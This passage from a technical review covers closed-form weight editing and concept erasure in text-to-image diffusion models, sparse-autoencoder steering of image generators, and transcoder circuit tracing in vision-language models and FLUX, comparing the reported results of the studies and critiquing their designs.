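
Every prompt therefore moves in the same direction, by an amount proportional to its dot product with the edited prompt. This is sometimes useful, because an edit to "a pack of roses" should also affect "a vase of roses". But editing Van Gogh's style can also alter Monet's. Raising λ shrinks the wanted and unwanted changes in the same proportion.

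### From language models to image generators

These methods descend from ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed for language models in 2022. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps a key **k**, such as the representation of "Paris", to a value **v** that carries facts about it. The edit is

$$W=W_0+\frac{(\mathbf v-W_0\mathbf k)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf k)^{\top}}{\mathbf k^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf k}$$

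where *C* summarises the keys that the model computes on Wikipedia text. The new matrix maps **k** exactly to **v** while changing the outputs for those other keys as little as possible. If *C* is the identity matrix, this is the single-edit formula above with λ = 0. MEMIT, from 2023, extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

| Method | Matrices changed | How researchers chose them |
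|---|---|---|
| ROME | Second MLP matrix in one layer of a language model | Causal tracing |
| MEMIT | Second MLP matrices in several layers | Causal tracing |
| TIME | Key and value matrices in all cross-attention layers | From the architecture |
| ReFACT | Second MLP matrix in one layer of the text encoder | Trial edits on a validation set |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers | From the architecture |
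| DiffQuickFix | Output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | Causal tracing |
| LocoEdit | Key and value matrices in a few neighbouring cross-attention layers | LocoGen |

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduces TIME, a method that changes what a model draws when the prompt leaves a detail open. To make roses blue by default, TIME edits the model so that the vector for "roses" in "a pack of roses" produces the same output as the vector for "roses" in "a pack of blue roses", which already contains information from the word "blue". The edit takes about 0.4 seconds and changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

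Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using CLIP to classify the images. After edits such as making dogs green, 88% of images for the edited prompt showed the new property, as did 69% for related prompts such as "a puppy". The edits also had the side effect seen in the two-dimensional example. For prompts that should not have changed, such as "a cat", 68% of images still matched the original description, down from 90% before editing.

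*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applies ROME's formula to the text encoder, after first finding **v** by optimisation. For a new president, the optimisation brings the encoder's output for "The President of the United States" close to its output for "Joe Biden" and away from its outputs for "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions. Each edit takes up to two minutes but changes only 0.24% of the parameters. On TIME's dataset, ReFACT succeeded on 98% of edited prompts and 88% of related ones, compared with 83% and 64% for TIME. It also left slightly more of the other prompts unchanged (79% against 76%). But it sometimes changed a celebrity's whole face when the edit was meant only to add glasses, an error that did not occur with TIME.

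UCE, by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaces the general penalty on changes with a list *P* of concepts to protect:

$$\min_W\ \sum_{i\in E}\|W\mathbf c_i-\mathbf v_i\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|W\mathbf c_j-W_0\mathbf c_j\|^2$$

Here *E* is the list of concepts to edit. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) keeps it unchanged and still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). But the perpendicular prompt (0, 1), which the original edit didn't change, now moves to (0.75, 0.25). Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room to edit some concepts without moving others, but a protected list still doesn't guarantee that concepts outside it will stay unchanged.

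DiffQuickFix applies the formula with the λ penalty to the one site that causal tracing found in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Basu and colleagues report that it takes under a second and is about 1,000 times faster than two fine-tuning methods, Concept Erasure and Concept Ablation. Its CLIP-Scores for removing styles and objects were comparable to theirs. For a set of outdated facts, such as the US president and the British monarch, the average similarity between the image and the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while similarity to the correct answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the images' similarity to the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. These scores don't measure whether the images are otherwise as good as before.

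LocoEdit applies almost the same formula to the layers that LocoGen selects. Basu and colleagues found that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it roughly matched earlier methods on styles, beat DiffQuickFix on facts and did slightly worse on objects. It removed styles less effectively from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and it failed on DeepFloyd.

### Does locating knowledge help in editing it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit, and the edits worked. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the edits worked because tracing had identified the right layers. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, measured the tracing effect of each fact at various layers, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer,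 as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

Tracing did not reliably show which layer of GPT-J to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

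ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing and strengthening facts. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to work on a prompt with the same noise that causal tracing uses. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, so it can change a fact that isn't stored in that layer.

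A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited site stored the knowledge. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem when editing a 7-billion-parameter language model to be more truthful. They used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each selected head made answers more truthful than doing the same to random heads. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the model. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had scored well on the probes.

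Image generators can also be edited in layers that causal tracing did not identify as causal. ReFACT edits MLPs at layers 7 and 9 of the text encoder, where causal tracing found no site. TIME and UCE edit cross-attention layers, most of which did not look causal either. However, one result seems to support causal tracing strongly. When Basu and colleagues applied DiffQuickFix's formula to each of the 11 self-attention layers that DiffQuickFix does not normally edit in the same text encoder, none of the edits removed the concept.

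The different targets probably explain this. DiffQuickFix takes its target from the layer's normal output for another caption. In a late layer, that replaces only what the layer adds, while the residual stream still carries the information about Van Gogh that earlier layers added. ReFACT searches for a target strong enough to override that information. Like the heads that Wang and Veitch selected, the first self-attention layer may therefore be special only for simple edits. Training the best possible edit at every layer of the text encoder would test this.

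LocoGen is more useful for choosing where to edit because its temporary prompt swap does much the same thing as the edit itself. LocoEdit changes the selected layers' matrices so that "Van Gogh" produces the outputs that "painting" used to produce. In DeepFloyd, Basu and colleagues found layers that controlled the image but could not edit them this way because LocoEdit, unlike LocoGen, remaps only the last word of the name and so misses what T5 stores in later tokens.

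They also argue that editing only the selected layers is better than editing them all. Their evidence is a set of example images in which editing every layer produced the wrong object or person. They did not measure how often this happens, and UCE gets good results without selecting layers by tracing. So far, the best-supported benefit of localization for editing is that fewer weights have to change.

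### Whether the concept is gone, and what else is damaged

Gandikota and colleagues removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, without listing any concepts to protect. They then prompted the model for each kind of object and ran an ImageNet classifier on the images. On average, the classifier recognised the removed object in 2.6% of images, down from 78.2% before the edit, although the figure for garbage trucks was 14.8%. It recognised the other nine objects in 79.8% of their images, about the same as before. After removal with a fine-tuning method called ESD-u, it still recognised the removed object in 12.6% of images, and recognised the others in only 63.2%.

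Broad concepts were harder to remove. After the researchers edited "nudity", a detector flagged 49% fewer images. Removing many concepts at once damaged the model. To test this, the researchers removed some of a list of 1,000 artists, protected the rest, and then generated images from ordinary captions.

| Artists removed | None | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between image and caption (CLIP-Score × 100) | 31.3 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 21.1 | 16.8 |
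| Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better) | 14.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 72.4 | 85.5 |

Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images. The formula points to a simpler explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors have 768 dimensions, so 1,000 edited vectors can cover nearly all the directions that an ordinary caption might use. The protected list also gets shorter as the number of removals grows, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing more artists from the effect of protecting fewer.

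Later methods make more edits by adding some training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE removes up to 100 concepts, and EMCID makes more than 1,000 changes at once by combining closed-form updates with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares UCE with six other methods on ten objects and three art styles. One of the six, RECE, repeats a closed-form edit several times, and the other five use training. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u and STEREO fine-tune the model in other ways. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the concept. The task-vector method trains the model to produce the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

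| Method | Removed concept still recognised (%) | Unrelated concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 52.8 |

In one test, UCE damaged unrelated concepts the least but also removed its target concepts the least thoroughly. In Gandikota and colleagues' earlier test, UCE removed objects more thoroughly than ESD-u, so the ranking of methods on removal depends on the concepts and settings. UCE preserved other concepts better than ESD-u in both tests.

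Researchers can often recover a removed concept from an edited model, so a 4.4% recognition rate on ordinary prompts doesn't show that UCE removed the concept from the weights. Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that steer a model away from a concept from those that destroy the model's ability to draw it, and they place UCE in the first group. This fits the formula, which changes only how a few of the U-Net's matrices process the prompt. Lu and colleagues also found that methods that removed concepts more thoroughly tended to do more damage to unrelated ones.

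*Empty SPACE* (2026) repeatedly applies a version of UCE's closed-form update to produce a sparse matrix. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE and LocoEdit as baselines because they need no retraining and don't depend on one architecture.

Such edits may still be less precise in newer architectures. Orgad and colleagues chose the key and value matrices because their inputs depend only on the prompt. After the first layer of FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention makes the vector **c** for "Van Gogh" vary with the image and denoising step, so an edit calculated from one image may work less well on another.

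## Sparse autoencoders inside image generators

A weight edit such as UCE changes every image a generator makes afterwards. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can instead raise or lower a feature while the model generates a single image, and can limit the change to part of that image.

Repeated denoising makes steering an image generator harder than steering CLIP. A layer of Stable Diffusion's U-Net often runs 50 times per image, on almost pure noise at the first step and a nearly finished picture at the last. The statistics of its activations change between steps, so a feature that responds to fur at step 40 may respond to something else at step 1. Different features may also represent the same concept at different steps.

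Some researchers avoid the problem by training SAEs on a model that needs only one denoising step. Others train a separate SAE for each stage, or a single SAE on activations from all steps. *TIDE* (2025), which studies the diffusion transformer PixArt, adjusts a single SAE's input according to the step.

### SAEs trained on one step

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL distilled to produce an image in one to four steps. Of the 11 transformer blocks in its U-Net that receive the prompt, they picked the four whose removal changed images most. They trained one SAE per block on what the block adds to the image representation (its output minus its input). Images from 1.5 million prompts, with 256 positions per image, gave each SAE 384 million vectors to train on.

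Without retraining, the SAEs still explained much of the variance when SDXL Turbo used four steps and when the original SDXL used 20. The active features at each step also closely resembled those at the next. This is good evidence that one dictionary can work for many steps. However, SDXL Turbo is derived from SDXL, so the transfer is weak evidence that the SAEs would work on unrelated models. Comparing neighbouring steps can also miss a gradual change.

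Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, found that the features representing a concept in SDXL change during denoising. They trained one SAE on the same four blocks and all 50 steps, then compared the five features that best represented a concept at each step with the top five at the first step. In the earliest of the four blocks, the average overlap (1 means all five features match) fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. Activity also shifted from that block towards later ones. Some of this change could come from the SAE itself, because it adds a learned, step-dependent bias to each feature.

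### Measuring what a feature does

To steer SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues add a feature's vector to a block's output at chosen image positions. The original SDXL needs an extra precaution because it uses classifier-free guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt ($\boldsymbol\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\boldsymbol\epsilon_\varnothing$), then exaggerates the difference:

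$$\tilde{\boldsymbol\epsilon}=\boldsymbol\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,(\boldsymbol\epsilon_c-\boldsymbol\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Suppose a feature shifts a prediction by $\boldsymbol\delta$. Adding it to both runs leaves their difference unchanged, so the result shifts by only $\boldsymbol\delta$. Adding it to just the run with the prompt shifts the result by $w\boldsymbol\delta$, and also subtracting it from the other run shifts it by $(2w-1)\boldsymbol\delta$. With *w* = 7.5, these shifts are 1, 7.5 and 14 times $\boldsymbol\delta$. This fits the researchers' results with a "tiger texture" feature. It had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when they added it to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

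One test of features' causal influence uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. Both runs start from the same noise. A segmentation model outlines the two animals, and features are ranked by how much larger their share of the activation is inside the pig than inside the bunny. The edit adds the top pig features to the bunny run and subtracts the top bunny features. A good edit raises the image's CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping its perceptual distance (LPIPS) from the original bunny image small.

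The test covered 296 pairs in nine categories of edit. For the same amount of change, SAE features brought the image closer to the new prompt than neurons did in every category except object deletion, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. SAE features also beat a simpler method that transfers the block's whole update without an SAE. But that method was also highly effective, and the SAE's results approached those of the simpler method as the researchers transferred more features. The SAE's main benefit is therefore finer control over how much to transfer, rather than access to effects that the raw activations can't produce.

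The four blocks, named by their place in the U-Net, appear to have different roles:

| Block | Apparent role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Removing it changes the sizes, orientation and framing of objects |
| mid.0 | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | Changing its features has subtle effects |
| up.0.0 | Local details | The edits used its features most for changing objects, content and pose |
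| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | The edits used its features most for colour, material, background and style |

Few edits used features from down.2.1, although removing that block changes the whole image. The paired runs share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions probably differ too little for the block's features to rank highly. The counts also show only which blocks the selected features came from, not how much each feature changed the image.

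### A larger model

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of the one-step version of FLUX.1, a transformer-based generator with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features never became active. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance, because a few dozen directions contain most of it and the remaining features had concentrated in those directions.

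The fix was to whiten the activations, which means rotating them onto their main directions of variation and rescaling each direction to the same variance. An error in a minor direction then counts as much as one in a major direction, so training pushes the SAE to represent both. Fewer than 30% of features were inactive after this change. Rescaling without the rotation worked about as well.

They also tested ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary from actual activations that the current dictionary reconstructs poorly. A vision-language model described each feature from the images that activated it most strongly, then tried to identify which new images matched the description. SAE and ITDA features scored about equally, and generally higher than neurons. On inspection, the SAE features tended to represent objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA features represented colours, textures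 and regions. The automated score doesn't measure this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to add a specific object to an image.

Shabalin and colleagues steered images by adding an SAE feature's direction to a middle layer's activations for part of the image, during the first five of seven denoising steps. Steering on all seven caused noticeable artifacts. The prompt also had to be related to the feature. For example, an "anime" feature changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features sometimes removed small details. The researchers give examples instead of success rates, so it is unclear how often steering works.

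Surkov and colleagues also steered FLUX, but added the feature at every layer from the same middle layer onwards. They report high-quality results on four-step and 25-step versions. Later layers may partly override a feature that is added at only one layer and doesn't fit the prompt, though neither study tests this.

### When layout and style become fixed

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used segmentation models to outline objects in 40,000 generated images, then labelled each feature with the objects that appeared where it was active. With these labels, they could use the activations at any of the three steps to predict where each object in the prompt would appear in the final image.

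The prediction was somewhat accurate even at the first step, when the model's own estimate of the final image showed nothing recognizable. The area where the predicted and actual outlines overlapped, divided by the total area they covered, averaged about 0.26. Two shapes of equal size would get this score if they shared about 41% of their area. Guessing where objects usually appear would also score above zero, so part of the 0.26 may not come from information about the particular image. By the middle step, accuracy had nearly levelled off.

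Tinaz and colleagues then used the features to change the images. In one test, they tried to confine each of ten objects to a chosen quarter of the image. In the other, they tried to give images from 1,000 prompts a cartoon, beach or painting look.

| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the target look | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
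| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Random placement of an object would succeed 25% of the time, so the layout was largely fixed by the middle stage. Style was easiest to change in the middle stage. Earlier attempts to change it mostly rearranged the picture, and later ones altered only fine texture. The 69% and 78% success rates are weaker evidence than they look, because any increase in similarity counted as a success, and an irrelevant change might increase similarity about half the time.

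The stages weren't tested under equal conditions. The researchers intervened on objects ten times more strongly in the early stage than in the middle one, and the late stage covered half as much of the denoising process as either of the others. The early "cartoon" feature was only the closest match by label to the middle-stage feature, so it may not have represented style at all. Still, the order agrees with Surkov and colleagues' finding that features from SDXL's style block start to work later than those from its composition block.

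### Removing concepts with features

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) removes concepts using two SAEs, one for styles and one for objects. Each SAE is trained on activations from a single U-Net block across all 50 denoising steps. SAeUron selects features that account for a larger share of total activation on images with the concept than on other images, which gave about two features per object. Whenever a selected feature is more active than average, SAeUron multiplies its activation by a negative number, which pushes the image away from the concept.

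They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles with its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table compares the method with UCE and with SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights that matter most to a concept. "Removed" is how often a classifier failed to recognise the unwanted concept. The other columns show how often the classifier recognised the concepts that should have stayed.

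| Accuracy (%) | UCE | SalUn | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style removed | 98.4 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Other styles kept | 60.2 | 90.4 | 98.7 |
| Objects kept | 47.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Object removed | 94.3 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Other objects kept | 39.4 | 96.4 | 90.1 |
| Styles kept | 34.7 | 99.6 | 76.8 |

SAeUron was the best of the three on styles, while SalUn was better on objects. UCE removed concepts well but damaged much more of the content it should have kept. UCE had preserved 75% to 80% of unrelated objects in tests by Gandikota and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, so its low scores here may be partly due to this model or the settings. SAeUron had an advantage because Cywiński and Deja trained its SAEs on prompts naming these same objects and styles.

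A ruined image also counts as a successful removal if the classifier can't recognise the object. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, used a vision-language model to check for damage such as grey patches. The model found artifacts in 57% of images after SAeUron removed an object, compared with 2% without removal. At a typical strength, SAeUron also pushed about 28% of activation values outside their normal distribution.

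Cassano and colleagues then used the same SAE just to locate the object. They replaced the activations at and around those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same image. Artifacts fell to 16.3%, while the removal rate hardly changed (85.4%, down from 87.2% in their rerun of SAeUron). Recognition of styles rose from 74.1% to 86.6%, though recognition of other objects fell by four points. This suggests that the SAE had found the right places and that the negative push caused much of the damage.

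They repeated the comparison with *SAEmnesia* (2025), which uses labels during training to tie each concept to one feature. In a sample of 150 images, human judges saw artifacts in 90.7% of those made with SAEmnesia's usual push and 10% of those made with replacement. The vision-language model had flagged 39.5% and 14%, so it probably understates the damage from pushing. The benchmark lacks the same measurement for UCE, so it can't show whether editing features or editing weights gives better images.

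Neither use of the SAE reliably stops someone from recovering a removed concept. Cywiński and Deja reported that prompts optimized to do this barely affected SAeUron. But when Cassano and colleagues ran such an attack on objects, SAeUron's removal rate fell from 83.7% to 34.2%, and the replacement method's fell from 84.6% to 28.3%.

SharedSAE allows another comparison with UCE, on 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity. A detector flagged 59 images from unmodified SDXL, 37 after UCE and only one after Lei and Yao suppressed the relevant features. A model that had stopped drawing people would also pass this test. Suppressing a feature can also have side effects. Removing a horse sometimes produced a person of roughly the same shape, and removing a green truck left green in its place. Suppression weakened styles such as cyberpunk but did not remove them, even with 50 features per block instead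 of ten.

### Moving along a manifold

An SAE feature provides only one direction for steering, and steering strongly along it can move activations far from anything the model normally produces. Fel and colleagues tried to avoid this in June 2026 with block-sparse featurizers, whose units are small groups of directions. They trained one on SDXL's composition block, with 16 directions per group, and found groups for pretzels, hats, men and coffee.

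To steer pretzels, they prompt SDXL for a pretzel and, during four denoising steps, hold that group's contribution at a value observed on another image. Different values give different versions of the pretzel. For hats, men and coffee, they first fit a Kohonen map, a grid that bends to follow the observed values while keeping neighbouring grid points close together. They then generate one image per grid point. Nearby points tend to give similar images, but the grid's two axes have no clear meaning.

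Following a curved path can change the version of a concept without changing its strength. Suppose the versions lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, distance from the origin measures how strongly the concept is present, and the current image is at (1, 0). Rotating by 90 degrees moves the image to (0, 1), still at distance 1, so only the version changes. Adding the direction (0, 1) instead moves it to (1, 1), which also increases the strength to 1.41, and adding that direction five times moves it to (1, 5), at a strength of 5.1. Cassano and colleagues saw similar growth in real activations, whose lengths were usually around 100 but reached 1,000 after steering.

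On a circle, rescaling the result could correct a push in a straight line, but an irregular curve has no such simple correction, so Fel and colleagues fit a map to observed values. Their approach resembles the patch replacement that reduced artifacts in SAeUron, since both insert values that the model has produced. However, a value taken from one image may still fit badly with the rest of another.

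So far, the evidence for manifold steering is grids of pictures, without scores or a direct comparison with SAE steering. A fair test would change images by the same amount with both methods and have people count the artifacts. It should include SAE steering that sets several features at once to observed values, because a group of SAE features can also trace a curve.

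## Tracing circuits with transcoders

Steering a feature shows how it affects the output, but not which earlier features activated it. In language models, researchers trace those causes with attribution graphs built from transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Between February and October 2026, four studies built such graphs for models that take in or produce images.

### How to build an attribution graph

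The researcher first trains a transcoder for each MLP layer. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector determines how strongly the layer's input activates the feature, and the feature adds its decoder vector to the layer's output in proportion to that activation.

Each graph describes a single input. The researcher runs the original model on that input, saves the attention weights and the scaling factors used in normalization, and holds them fixed. Everything between one transcoder and the next is then linear. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* at the same token as

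$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,(\mathbf d_s\cdot\mathbf e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf d_s$ its decoder vector and $\mathbf e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every input, so only the activation varies. A fuller version also covers effects that pass through attention:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\mathbf d_s^{\top}J\,\mathbf e_t$$

The matrix *J* sums all the routes from where the source writes to where the target reads, using the saved attention weights. The residual replacement model instead had to estimate its edges with gradients that passed through the MLPs.

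A transcoder does not reproduce its MLP's output exactly, so the graph includes an error node for each layer and token to account for the difference.

Suppose a whisker feature feeds into a cat-face feature in a later layer, with two-dimensional vectors and no biases or normalization. The whisker decoder is (0.6, 0.8) and the cat-face encoder is (1, 0.5), so their dot product is 1. On the patch over the cat's nose, the whisker feature has an activation of 3 and contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to the cat-face feature. On the next patch, its activation is 4. An attention head at the nose patch gives that neighbour a weight of 0.25 and, for simplicity, copies its vector unchanged, which contributes 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1. The transcoder missed (0.4, 0.2) of the earlier MLP's output at the nose patch, so the error node contributes 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the original patch embedding contributes another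 0.5, the cat-face feature receives 5 in total, and features account for 80% of it.

The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. In language models, Ameisen and colleagues typically removed 90% of the nodes and lost only 20% of the explained behaviour.

Before pruning, the contributions add up exactly, but they would do so even with a useless transcoder, with nearly everything in the error nodes. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the graph is right, and researchers have to change features and check whether the effects match the graph. Anthropic released its tracing tools in May 2025, and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only partially.

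### Images inside a language model

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens, which a 34-layer language model processes together with the words of the prompt. The researchers trained transcoders only for the language model's MLPs, so their graphs begin at the vision encoder's output. Each transcoder keeps the 48 strongest features per token.

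Gemma's image tokens can attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones, so the graph needs edges in both directions between them. Labelling features was harder because an image token has no text to read. Yang and colleagues used heatmaps of where the vision encoder had attended, but these sometimes didn't highlight the relevant part of the picture. They also collected small sets of related images. For instance, thirty photographs of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to interpret. Building a graph took 20 minutes on one GPU, but finding example inputs for about 1,000 of its features took 20 GPU-hours. People then grouped similar features by hand.

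In one test, Gemma received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". The researchers suppressed middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated features they had found in a graph for a picture of Earth. Later features and the answer changed to match Earth. The researchers judged the results by inspection and gave no success rates. They ran the interventions in a replacement model, which has transcoders in place of Gemma's MLPs. The experiment therefore shows that the replacement model follows the graph, which is weaker evidence than the same result in Gemma itself.

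Another graph traced Gemma's answer that a six-fingered hand had five fingers. It showed a path from visual features for a hand, through features for the number five, to the output "5". The main text describes features for "six" as suppressed, but in the appendix the researchers report finding no such feature. They suspect that the vision encoder failed to pass on information about the sixth finger. The transcoders could also have missed a weak "six" feature, and tracing the encoder would help distinguish between the two explanations.

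In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained new transcoders on the same model, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active per token. On average, the transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 4.8% for SAEs of the same size.

They used each method to find the ten image patches that mattered most to a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In their examples, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more than removing the SAE's. This difference is hard to attribute to how the transcoder represents the computation, because of how patches are scored. Each patch's score is the sum, over all features, of activation × decoder vector × gradient, which equals the reconstructed MLP output, minus a constant, times the gradient. A transcoder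 and an SAE that reconstruct the output equally well should therefore rank patches similarly, and any difference has to come from their errors or constants.

As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired pictures with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the top patches hardly changed the answer's probability. But removing any patches would have little effect if Gemma doesn't use the picture, even if the method chose them badly. The graphs are more informative here because they showed very few connections from the image to the answer.

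The same researchers also tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of a graph. They trained a classifier on five properties of the graphs for 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated. One property was how many tokens apart the connected features were. The classifier's AUC was 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5. Connections spanned an average of 64.5 tokens in hallucinated answers and 69.6 in correct ones. That gap could partly reflect the lengths of the questions or answers, so the classifier needs to be compared with one that uses only length.

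### Tracing an image generator

Activation statistics in FLUX.1 change from one denoising step to the next, so Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, gave each transcoder the step *t* as well. A small network turns *t* into a scale and a shift for each entry of the MLP's input $\mathbf x$:

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x\odot(1+\mathrm{scale}(t))+\mathrm{shift}(t)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. To see whether this helped, the researchers retrained some transcoders without it. For image tokens, it made almost no difference. For text tokens, one transcoder's error doubled, and another needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. This is surprising, since the picture changes from step to step while the prompt stays the same.

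Researchers trained separate transcoders for image and text tokens in the first 16 blocks of a version of FLUX.1 that takes four denoising steps. The circuit graphs don't cover the remaining 41 blocks. Each graph explains a single feature at one position and step, not a whole picture.

Mazur and colleagues built a graph at every step for 20 image features. Text sources accounted for 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. In a supporting test, suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 images, but suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none. A 50-step version of FLUX.1 showed the same shift from text to image, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text still accounted for 36% of the attribution near the end.

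FLUX.1 tends to draw "a white stop sign" in red, and the researchers then used a graph to correct this. In the graph for a feature that responds to red areas, text features that associate "stop sign" with red contribute positively, and features for "white" contribute negatively. Suppressing the red feature together with three of the associated text features usually gave the requested colour.

Any set of four features might have worked as well, so Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the three features used alongside the first. They generated 30 images for each of eight prompts, and an annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

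| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Plus three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Plus three that tend to fire with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph's features did better on colour than features that fire together, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had already used three of the eight prompts to demonstrate the graph's features. The main advantage of the graph's features was that they destroyed fewer objects. The gap was wider in the 50-step version of FLUX.1. Among images that started out red, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 82% and destroyed the object in 7%, compared with 63% and 31% for features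 that fire together. A vision-language model made those judgements.

Graphs also show inhibition, which a list of active features cannot. One text feature that fires on "dog" had negative edges to features for cats. Suppressing only the dog features turned the dog into a cat in one of 36 images. Reversing the text feature as well did so in 13. The intervention strengths also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the text feature's effect.

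Some plausible features gave almost no control over the image. For prompts like "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness, but amplifying them only raised the share of rooms without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time.

### Abstract words in vision transformers

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced circuits in vision transformers, using a version of CLIP's ViT-B-32 and DINOv2. They asked how a model recognizes an icon for an abstract word such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own. They hypothesized that the model relies on concrete stand-ins, such as fire or an upset face. They call circuits that do this metonymic, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for a related thing.

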